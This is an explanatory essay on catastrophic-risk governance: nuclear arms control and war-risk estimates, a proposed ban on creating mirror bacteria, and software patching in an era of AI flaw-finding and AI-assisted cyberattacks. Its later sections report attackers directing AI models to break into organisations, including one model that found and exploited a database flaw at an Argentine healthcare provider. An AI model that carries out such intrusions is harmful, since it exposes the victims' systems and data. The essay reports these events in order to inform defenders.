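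Arms reduction has the most visible results. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world had about 70,300 warheads in 1986. It now has 12,187, about 83% fewer. Russia also turned 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, into fuel for American power plants. But about 9,745 of the remaining warheads are in military stockpiles for possible use, and missiles and aircraft carry some 4,012 of these. Having fewer warheads would make a war less destructive, but not necessarily less likely.

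### Arms control after New START

New START was the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and up to 18 inspections of the other's sites each year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington had declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, complained that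 talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and declared that nobody must ever fight a nuclear war. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, notes that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on the same principle in 1985. They signed a treaty two years later that abolished a whole class of missiles, so a declaration like this can lead to arms reductions, but nothing yet indicates that the new one will.

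China is the main obstacle to a wider treaty. SIPRI estimates that it has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country. Americans understandably don't want limits that ignore this growth. But even 1,000 Chinese warheads would be only about a quarter of the American stockpile, and China has little reason to accept limits that would keep it at a disadvantage.

The world's total number of nuclear warheads fell for decades because the United States and Russia dismantled old warheads faster than anyone deployed new ones. SIPRI expects this to reverse. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) already lists about 130 more usable warheads than a year earlier. France is enlarging its arsenal and, like Britain, no longer publishes its size. In May, the NPT review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Continued safety depends on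 people working to maintain it, and on the United States and Russia limiting their arms, which they have largely stopped doing.

### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that received signals from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and Soviet leaders feared a surprise American attack.

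A siren sounded, and the screen showed that the United States had launched a missile. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Four more launches appeared over the next few minutes. A missile from the American Midwest would take about half an hour to arrive, and the target country's leaders would need most of that time to decide what to do.

Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he had learned to expect an American attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, not five, and that he didn't fully trust the system, which was new. Operators watching the satellite images could also see no missiles. Still, he put his chances of being right at about even. After some twenty minutes, nothing had landed. Investigators eventually concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines. His superiors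 reprimanded him for not filling in the log.

Some of this was clearly luck. Petrov was an engineer who did not usually work that shift, and he thought a career soldier would have passed on the warning as the rules required. If the sunlight had produced a hundred false missiles instead of five, he would have lost his best reason for doubting them.

Petrov was not the only safeguard, however, and he could not launch anything himself. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet commanders would probably have waited for other evidence, and ground radars would have shown no missiles. If another officer had an even chance of reporting the attack as real, and the leaders then had a one in fifty chance of firing before the radars contradicted the report, the alarm carried a 1% risk of war. If the leaders' chance of firing was one in five, the risk was 10%. Nobody knows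 which figure is closer, and this uncertainty affects every estimate of the risk of nuclear war.

### Estimates of the yearly risk

There has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so researchers cannot estimate the risk by counting cases, as they do for car crashes. In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, broke the problem into steps. He judged that events that could start a crisis as bad as the Cuban one happen about three times in fifty years, or 6% a year, and that one in three leads to such a crisis. He estimated a 10 to 50% chance that the crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and a 10 to 50% chance that this use would grow into full-scale war. Multiplying the four numbers gives a 0.02% to 0.5% chance per year of a full-scale war starting this way.

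Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler (2013) modelled only wars that begin with a false alarm like Petrov's. They combined the number of known false alarms with assumptions about how leaders would react, and estimated the chance of such a war at roughly 0.02% to 7% a year. In 2005 US Senator Richard Lugar surveyed 85 security experts, whose average estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere within ten years was 29%. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2024 that its median expert gave a 5% chance of a nuclear event killing more than ten million people by 2045, while skilled amateur forecasters gave 1%.

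The table converts these into yearly rates and applies the hazard-rate formula, assuming that each rate stays constant.

| Estimate | Yearly chance | Chance within a century | Chance of eighty years without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, low (also Barrett and colleagues, low) | 0.02% | 2% | 98% |
| Skilled forecasters, 2024 | 0.05% | 5% | 96% |
| Experts, 2024 | 0.24% | 22% | 82% |
| Hellman, high | 0.5% | 39% | 67% |
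| Lugar's experts, 2005 | 3.4% | 97% | 6% |
| Barrett and colleagues, high | 7% | 99.9% | 0.3% |

The highest yearly figure is about 350 times the lowest. Some of the gap arises because the estimates cover different events, since a terrorist attack with one bomb would count for Lugar but not for Hellman. Most of the gap comes from different guesses about how people would behave in situations that have happened once or never. The last column shows that the record since 1945 makes the two highest rates hard to believe, at least as averages over the whole period, but barely helps to choose among the others. Those others still imply very different risks. At 0.02% a year, a person born today will probably never see a nuclear war, while at 0.5% the chance of one during an eighty-year life is about one in three.

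### What eighty years without nuclear war proves

Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan, two American political scientists, argued over this record in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Waltz thought it showed that deterrence works. Before 1945, leaders often went to war because they expected to win, or to lose only a little. A leader facing a nuclear opponent can see that even a few warheads getting through would do damage that outweighs anything victory could gain, so the possibility of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. Waltz expected new nuclear states to become cautious for the same reason, and thought a slow spread of the weapons might make the world safer.

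Sagan replied that armed forces, not abstract states, look after the weapons, and that large organisations follow routines, hide their mistakes and protect their own interests. He had gone through American records for *The Limits of Safety* (1993), partly to test Perrow's theory of normal accidents, and found many more near misses than he expected. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin the wrong bell rang, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed interceptors, believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

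Waltz and Sagan could draw opposite conclusions from the same incident. Waltz emphasized that somebody had always stopped in time, which suggests that people become extremely careful when the stakes are this high. Sagan thought that stopping often depended on chance, and that the known incidents were a minimum because the people responsible had reasons not to report them. Sagan has the stronger argument about accidents, since a system kept safe by care alone would not have needed a car on the runway to stop its planes. But he says less about why leaders in serious crises, including Kennedy and Khrushchev, looked so hard for a way out.

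Later events have not settled the matter. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. They fought in the mountains around Kargil the next year, and went to war again in May 2025. Nuclear weapons did not prevent either war, though both stayed limited. John Mueller, another political scientist, doubts that deterrence explains much of the long peace between the great powers. He argued in 1988 that after two world wars they did not want a third, with or without the bomb. If he is right, the long peace is poor evidence for Waltz, but it isn't evidence of luck either.

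Waltz and Sagan may both be largely right, because they were mostly describing different ways for a war to start. Fear of retaliation makes a deliberate attack less likely. It doesn't prevent a cloud from being mistaken for a missile, and it can make that mistake more dangerous, because a country that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has a reason to launch as soon as it receives a warning. Waltz's own argument implies that a country with missile submarines doesn't need to launch so quickly. Some strategists object that rivals who had taken their missiles off alert might race to put them back on alert in a crisis. According to SIPRI, between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads remain on high alert.

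## Preventing mirror bacteria before they exist

The treaties on nuclear weapons came after several countries already had the weapons. Biologists are trying to act earlier on mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Some of the people best placed to make them now want everyone to agree not to do so, because they doubt that any later safety measure would be enough.

### What a mirror bacterium would be

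Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely from the opposite forms. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all of a cell's molecules at once.

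Alone in a dish, a mirror bacterium would grow much like an ordinary one. The differences would appear when it met other organisms, because living things recognise, attack and digest one another with molecules that must fit together, as a right hand fits a right glove. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, describe what would happen when these molecules did not fit. Viruses, the most common cause of death among bacteria, could not multiply in a mirror cell because it could not read their genes. Single-celled predators might swallow the cell but would struggle to digest it. Animals first detect bacteria by binding to certain molecules that bacteria carry, and nearly all of these are chiral, so the mirror versions might not bind. The slower part of the immune system, which makes antibodies, could in principle recognise a mirror cell. But it needs signals from the faster part and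 has to cut up the bacterium's proteins, and both processes would probably work poorly.

The evidence for this comes from mirror molecules, which chemists have made and studied for decades. In experiments, mirror proteins resist cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Researchers could still detect a strand of mirror DNA in pond water after a year, while ordinary DNA lasted a day. Cooper and Sweere also compare mirror infections to two inherited disorders that each disable a large part of the immune system. At least 40% of patients with these disorders die despite aggressive treatment. A mirror bacterium might evade more defences than either disorder removes, though Cooper and Sweere admit that the comparison is imperfect because some defences do not depend on chirality.

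A mirror bacterium would also have trouble finding food, because many nutrients would have the wrong handedness. Others have no handedness, so it would probably grow slowly rather than starve. It would spread only if its cells divided faster than they died. Suppose that for every 100 ordinary bacteria in a pond, 100 divide and 100 die each day, so the population stays level. Mirror cells divide half as often, but viruses and predators, which cannot harm them, cause three quarters of the ordinary deaths. Then for every 100 mirror cells, 50 divide and only 25 die each day, so they multiply. If viruses and predators cause only a quarter of the ordinary deaths, 75 mirror cells die each day and the population disappears.

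The balance would differ from place to place, and the bacteria would need only some places where it favoured them. Animals, travellers and ocean currents could then spread the bacteria, which would evolve to use more kinds of food. Cooper and Sweere think removing them would be essentially impossible.

### The warning of December 2024

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, is the main warning. Its 38 signers came from ten countries and included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, according to an article by two of them in Think Global Health. They could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species, including humans.

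Some of the signers had hoped to make mirror bacteria. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes the earlier enthusiasm of one signer, George Church, who had suggested with the writer Ed Regis that mirror life would be safe because it would not interact with other life. As with CFCs, the property that had made the invention look safe became the reason to fear it. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants totalling nearly $4 million to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Most of the signers said that they had started out sceptical of the danger, which makes their warning more credible but doesn't prove it correct.

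They judged that the capability was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. Later estimates are usually 10 to 30 years, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), which the research organisation RAND published in November, gives the same range. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* estimates the cost at about half a billion dollars. Cooper and Sweere warn that such timelines are hard to predict, because one breakthrough can remove a major obstacle and a step that looks simple can take years.

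The signers considered several ways to make mirror bacteria safe or to fight them if they escaped. The table combines their reasoning with Cooper and Sweere's.

| Measure | What it could do | Why it might not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| High-security laboratories | Keep most bacteria in | Equipment fails and people make mistakes |
| Bacteria that need an artificial nutrient | Stop them growing outside the laboratory | They might evolve around the need, or somebody could remove it |
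| Antibiotics that work on mirror cells | Treat some patients | Antibiotics normally rely on the immune system to finish the job |
| Resistant crops | Protect some farmland | Nobody could do the same for most wild species |
| Mirror viruses that attack mirror bacteria | Reduce their numbers | They would be unlikely to eliminate them everywhere |

Most of these measures would do some good, but the signers mainly objected that nobody could apply them across the whole living world. The technical report behind the warning, which Hanks quotes in The Debrief, concludes that mirror viruses would have "little realistic prospect" of preventing the large, irreversible harms.

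Containment has to be extraordinarily good if a single escape could cause irreversible harm. Cooper and Sweere cite a count of roughly 70 human-caused exposures to high-risk pathogens between 1975 and 2016, most of them accidents, and think the true number is probably higher. As an invented example, suppose that fifty laboratories keep mirror bacteria, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of an escape that takes hold. The chance of no such escape in twenty years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. One such escape per thousand laboratory-years would be tolerable for most pathogens, because doctors could control the outbreak, but it is far too many if the first outbreak can't be controlled.

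The signers therefore recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked funders to refuse such work, and suggested controls on a few components that would bring someone close to a finished cell. They also supported research into detection and defences in case prevention fails, as long as it doesn't involve making mirror bacteria.

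### How the pause on gene splicing ended

Biologists had paused some work on a new technology once before. By the early 1970s they could cut a gene out of one organism and splice it into another. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, including giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance and adding genes from animal viruses, some of which cause tumours. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

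In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most gene-splicing work could resume with precautions matched to its estimated risk, but that a few of the most dangerous experiments should still not be attempted. Ordinary splicing would need only good laboratory practice. Riskier work would need sealed rooms, filtered air and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into rules with four levels of laboratory containment.

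Researchers then tested whether the dangers were real. In one set of experiments, Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at the institutes put the genes of a mouse tumour virus into gut bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice caught the virus far less easily from the bacteria than from the virus itself, if at all. Officials began to relax the rules in the late 1970s, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only simple precautions. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria. The pause of 1974 was replaced by safety precautions that laboratories still match to the risk.

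James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter and later regretted it because he thought the danger had been imaginary. The pause lasted only seven months, though strict rules slowed some research for several years afterwards. Skeptics of the warning about mirror bacteria can fairly point out that eminent biologists have been too worried before.

### Why the same approach might not work

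Gene splicers could recover from small failures. If a weakened bacterium had escaped in 1977, it would most likely have died out, and officials could have tightened the rules. But the most informative test of whether a mirror bacterium would spread through nature might be an accidental release. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) conclude in the RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that adapting the rules as research advances offers little protection, because there are few reliable early warnings and, once someone first succeeds in making a mirror bacterium, it might already be too late to defend against it.

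But in 1974 nobody was sure that small failures would be survivable. Biologists learned this partly from experiments, and they can still learn a lot about mirror bacteria without making one. Cooper and Sweere suggest growing ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients. These bacteria should face much the same difficulty as a mirror bacterium would in an ordinary pond. Such results could justify relaxing a ban, as the mouse experiments helped to relax the rules on gene splicing. But they would be less direct evidence than the mouse experiments were, and wrongly relaxing the ban would be much harder to correct.

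Gene splicing was also available to far more people. By the mid-1970s many laboratories could do it with fairly cheap equipment, so a permanent ban would have been hard to enforce. Nobody can make a mirror bacterium today, and the likely expense would limit who could try, which makes prevention easier for now. That advantage may not last, because once one laboratory succeeds, others could copy its method, perhaps without its safeguards. The signers want several difficult, expensive and slow steps to stand in the way of anyone who tries, and they want governments to review the controls as the science advances.

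Finally, a ban on mirror bacteria would sacrifice much less than a permanent ban on gene splicing would have, because there was no other way to get splicing's main benefits. Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a mirror bacterium. The signers thought that the other foreseeable uses were few and also had alternatives.

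### Whether the danger is overstated

At a workshop in Washington in September 2025, several scientists questioned the evidence that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises the workshop without endorsing any side. Karl Thompson said that significant evidence needed to judge the threat was missing. Others asked whether mirror organisms could survive in nature at all, since biologists base their expectations on species that succeeded, and the fossil record is full of species that failed. Some mirror-form amino acids and sugars also occur in nature, so at least some organisms already digest them.

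The signers accept much of this uncertainty. One of them, Michael Kay, said there was too little information to estimate the risk definitively, according to IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*. They argue that uncertainty is a reason not to make the bacteria, because a ban can be lifted if it proves mistaken, while a release probably cannot be undone. On its own, this argument would justify banning almost anything for which someone can imagine a catastrophe. It is stronger here because laboratory tests support specific parts of the case, especially the weak immune response to mirror proteins. The evidence is thinner for worldwide spread, which depends on how fast the bacteria would multiply and die in environments that nobody can yet test directly. But even a critic who put the chance of worldwide spread at 1% could reasonably support a ban, provided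 that it sacrificed little of value.

*Mirror life at the crossroads* describes symposia in Japan where speakers argued that making mirror life would greatly speed up work on new drugs and on materials such as mirror silk. If mirror bacteria could produce these much more cheaply than chemists can, a ban would sacrifice a real benefit. Other scientists worry that restrictions would also hinder research on mirror molecules. The signers address most of this worry by recommending no new restrictions on mirror molecules for medicine and basic science, or on most work with artificial cells. But they also want governments to consider monitoring purchases of some mirror building blocks, and to prevent anyone from producing certain larger components. Researchers who don't intend to make a bacterium might therefore face more paperwork or have to give up some projects.

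### From a warning to policy

Scientists have found it easier to agree that nobody should create mirror life than to agree on how far research towards it should go. Participants at a 2025 conference on the legacy of Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Ireland (2026) takes its title, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, from John Glass, a signer who believes that nearly everyone agrees with him. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further than the statement and recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, but the main British research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

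At the Washington workshop, James Smith, another signer, asked for clear technical milestones at which researchers would stop and review the evidence. Romy Chakraborty thought it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that Gérard Escher argued in Geneva for a few narrow red lines instead of a broad framework meant to anticipate every danger. Narrow limits would interfere less with useful research, but they would work only if scientists could identify the dangerous steps in advance.

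The United States has taken the most concrete step. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for experiments that make biological agents more dangerous, and a footnote includes creating mirror organisms among them. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy covers far more than mirror life, and the American Society for Microbiology objected that its broad categories would hinder efforts to fight infectious diseases, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Mirror bacteria could therefore become part of a larger dispute in which many biologists oppose the restrictions.

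A funding rule also does not stop privately funded laboratories, and according to the policy, a complete halt would need new legislation. In September 2026 the Chinese magazine *Science and Technology Review* reported that no government had passed a law against mirror-life research.

A national law would leave laboratories in other countries free to create mirror bacteria, so a ban is a weakest-link good that one country could defeat. But countries have less reason to break such a ban than one on nuclear weapons, because a mirror bacterium would endanger whoever released it. Kalra and colleagues still think that some countries might try to create one, because they reject the warnings or believe they could control it as a weapon. They advise the United States to work with China on shared risk assessments, and to promise not to develop mirror life even if it suspects that another country is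 doing so. Secret defensive work could look like a weapons programme and start the race it was meant to prevent. For the same reason, the signers of the 2024 warning wanted any research on countermeasures to be open and international.

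## Repairing software flaws after release

Software companies rely on having time to correct their mistakes, which a mirror bacterium might not allow. They sell products they know contain errors and keep fixing them for years, because nobody knows how to write millions of lines of code without errors. Some of those errors let an outsider read private data or take control of the machine. Unlike a road with a badly designed bend, software has opponents who deliberately search for its flaws and look for another once one is fixed.

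### From discovery to an installed fix

Usually, someone discovers a flaw and reports it privately to the software's maker. The maker then writes and releases a correction, called a patch, which users install. Researchers who report flaws normally keep quiet for a fixed period (Google's Project Zero team allows 90 days). The secrecy gives the maker time to write the patch, and the deadline discourages delay.

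Releasing a patch largely ends the secrecy around the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the old version of the program with the new one and work out what changed. A patch therefore also helps attackers find the flaw in unpatched machines.

*Exposure* is the time between a working attack and the installed fix. If attackers have a working attack *a* days after the patch comes out, and an organisation installs the patch after *i* days, its exposure is *i* − *a* days, or zero if it installs the patch first. When attackers find a flaw before the maker does, *a* is negative, and even an organisation that installs the patch within minutes has been exposed. Such a flaw is called a zero-day because the maker has had no days to fix it.

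### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry began spreading by itself between Windows computers, encrypting their files and demanding about $300 to unlock them. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Microsoft had released a patch 59 days earlier for the flaw that WannaCry exploited.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch | 0 |
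| 14 April | A group called the Shadow Brokers publishes a working attack developed by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry spreads | 59 |
| 27 June | A second program, NotPetya, uses the same flaw | 105 |

An organisation that took four weeks to install the patch was never exposed to the published attack. One that took 90 days was exposed for 59 of them, and WannaCry arrived during that time. The NSA had reportedly kept its attack for more than five years before Microsoft learned of the flaw. Throughout those years, everyone who used Windows was exposed to the agency and to anyone who stole its tools.

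In England, the National Audit Office found that WannaCry had disrupted at least 81 of 236 health service trusts, and officials estimated that about 19,000 appointments were cancelled. The health service's computer agency had told trusts in March and again in April to install the patch. Every infected organisation was running a version of Windows that lacked the patch or was too old to receive ordinary patches. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, limited the damage by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran, which stopped most of the spread within hours.

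Despite all the publicity, some owners still had not installed the patch six weeks later, when NotPetya did billions of dollars of damage. It also spread with stolen passwords, so it reached some patched machines.

### Removing a whole class of flaws

Engineers can also change how they write software so that one kind of flaw hardly ever occurs. The best evidence comes from memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. The older languages C and C++ rely on the programmer to avoid these flaws. Newer languages such as Rust check for them automatically and reject most code that could cause them.

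In 2019, memory-safety flaws made up 76% of the security flaws in Google's Android phone software. By Google's count, the share fell to 24% in 2024 and below 20% in 2025. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, so the share did not fall just because other flaws became more common.

Google did this without rewriting most of its old code. Its engineers wrote a growing share of new code in Rust and kept patching the rest. This worked because flaws are concentrated in recent code. Google found that five-year-old code had between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code, since people had been finding and fixing them. It estimates that its Rust code has about a thousand times fewer memory-safety flaws per line than its C and C++ code. The comparison is imperfect because engineers chose which parts to write in Rust, but that could hardly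 explain so large a difference.

In Haddon's terms, a safer language is a passive measure because it protects phone owners who never think about security. It also leaves attackers no way to adapt within that class of flaw, though they can move to another. Rust, for example, does not stop a programmer from forgetting to check a password. A known remedy may also go unused for decades. Some websites can mistakenly run text entered by a visitor as a database command. Programmers have known how to prevent this since about 2000, but attackers still find vulnerable sites.

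### AI systems that find and fix flaws

In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in widely used open-source programs. The seven teams' systems found 54 of them, more than three quarters, compared with 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. They patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11 of those. Each task cost about $152 on average, far less than a specialist would charge.

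In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The company withheld the model from general release and gave access to about fifty organisations that make or maintain important software, so that they could start repairs before attackers had anything similar. This head start for defenders was a small case of differential technological development. Mozilla, one of the organisations that used the model, fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser.

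When Anthropic announced the programme, however, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Finding flaws had been the slowest part of the cycle, but now the later steps took longer. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system used on most of the world's servers, had patched over a thousand flaws in a month. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws that Mythos had exposed.

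Installing patches this quickly also causes failures. In mid-November several large American banks had outages, and so did an internal communications system at the NSA. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini that badly installed patches were linked to both. If, hypothetically, one patch in a thousand breaks something important, a company that installs twenty a month will have such a failure about once every four years, while one that installs a thousand a month will have about one a month. Testing each patch more carefully would prevent some of these failures, but it would also leave the company exposed for longer.

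Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, told Forlini that discoveries should peak and then decline as companies fix the underlying problems. In Johnson (2026), *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, compares the coming years to a forest fire that also clears the brush. The Android figures partly support them, since old code did become safer as people worked through it. But discoveries will decline only if people remove flaws faster than they add them. Most flaws are in new code, and companies are using AI to write it faster than ever.

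### The rise in attacks since September 2026

Attackers can also use AI to search for flaws. The NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly increase attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes. This warning was specific and early enough to act on, so Collingridge's dilemma was fairly mild here.

On 24 November 2026, the centre's Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026) reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers had combined software designed for testing an organisation's defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes their finding that none of the weaknesses was new. The attackers were faster and more thorough than before, and paid less per attempt.

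Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described one such attack, on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked an AI model to find a way in, giving it almost no other instructions. Johnson reports that within 90 minutes the model had found and exploited a type of database flaw that programmers have known how to prevent since about 2000.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, compared with fewer than seven a day from April to June. The total since April was 2,094, against 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year. Anderson, O'Neill and Gale (2026), in *Japan's Cyberattack Surge Tests Its Push to Strengthen Defenses*, cite experts who think AI has helped criminals exploit the country's outdated systems and overcome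 the language barrier that used to protect it.

The Japanese figures are good evidence that breaches surged, but weaker evidence that AI caused the surge. *Double Trouble* explains that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many of its customers, so the 830 reports may come from fewer than 830 attacks. The regulator counts breaches regardless of the tools attackers used, and the belief that many involved AI comes from people who study the attacks. Still, British and American officials describe the same change in the same months, so a purely Japanese explanation is unlikely.

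The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning dated 5 December, describes AI-assisted campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and police forces. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI.) *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the bureau did not name the victims. Another federal agency said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks using automated AI tools.

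### Whether good practice would have been enough

The NCSC's staff also claimed that good security practice can prevent "nearly everything the NCSC has seen". If they are right, the harm comes mostly from neglected maintenance, and people already know how to reduce it.

Much of the evidence supports them. The attack in Argentina used a flaw that the organisation could have removed years ago. WannaCry also supports them, because the National Audit Office concluded that trusts could have protected themselves by managing their internet firewalls properly, whether or not they had installed the patch.

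But the claim covers only the attacks the centre has seen. Current AI attack tools are noisy and easy for defenders to notice, but Martin reports the centre's warning that later tools may be stealthier. Undetected attacks could differ from detected ones, and the attacks that good practice fails to stop may also be the hardest to notice.

Haddon's objection to blaming careless drivers also applies here. After an attack, an expert can almost always name a precaution that would have stopped it, but that doesn't mean thousands of organisations with limited money and staff could have taken every such precaution in advance. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) partly accepts this when it blames years of "tech on the cheap" and calls for urgent investment.

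Good practice has also become more demanding. A week after the reassuring post, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations to reassess their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice, which includes patching internet-connected systems within hours instead of days. Patching within a week, which was good practice by 2024 standards, is now too slow.

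The centre was responding to a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had built a simulated company network that followed many recommended defences and contained no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its usual safeguards switched off, broke into the most protected part of the network in all twelve attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven attempts it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

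No security team was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It also expects openly available models to reach similar ability during 2027. Its statement about good practice is therefore probably accurate for the attacks of autumn 2026, most of which used weaker models, but it may not stay accurate for long.

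### Who cannot install a patch in time

Attackers were already faster than most of their targets before the latest AI models. Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, estimated that attackers took an average of 63 days after a patch to start using a flaw in 2018 and 2019, 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and five days in 2023. These averages leave out zero-days, which attackers use before a patch exists, and the many flaws that nobody attacks. Verizon reported in 2024 that organisations needed about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. The two companies studied different sets of flaws, but a gap of fifty days is too large for that difference to explain.

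If attackers get faster, an organisation that installs patches as quickly as before can become exposed. In 2017, a hospital that took 28 days to install Microsoft's patch was protected three days before the attack was published. If attackers had needed one day instead of 31, the same hospital would have been exposed for 27 days.

When attacks take less effort, each day of exposure also becomes more dangerous. A small, obscure firm used to have some protection because few criminals would spend a week attacking it. Suppose such a firm takes 55 days to patch a flaw that attackers can already use, and the chance of an attack is one in 10,000 each day. Its total risk is about 0.5%. If automation raises the daily chance to one in 100, the total risk rises to about 42%, and the firm would have to patch in about 13 hours to bring it back to 0.5%. The daily chances are invented, but they illustrate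 why the NCSC now talks about patching in hours.

Many organisations can't work that quickly. A hospital scanner may run on an ordinary version of Windows that only its manufacturer is allowed to update, and switching it off means cancelling appointments. Factory and power equipment often outlasts its software support by many years, so no patch exists. The NCSC's advice, as KBY Technologies reports it, is to disconnect such systems from the internet or replace them, and meanwhile to assume that somebody may already have broken in. Disconnecting from the internet protects a scanner that works just as well on a closed network, but is much less useful to an organisation whose old system is the website where customers place orders.

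An organisation that can't shorten its exposure can still limit the damage by keeping tested backups and separating its most important systems from the rest. The FBI also recommends letting software cut off a suspicious account or machine automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. In a hospital, a false alarm could cut off something doctors need, so somebody has to decide in advance which machines the software may not disconnect.

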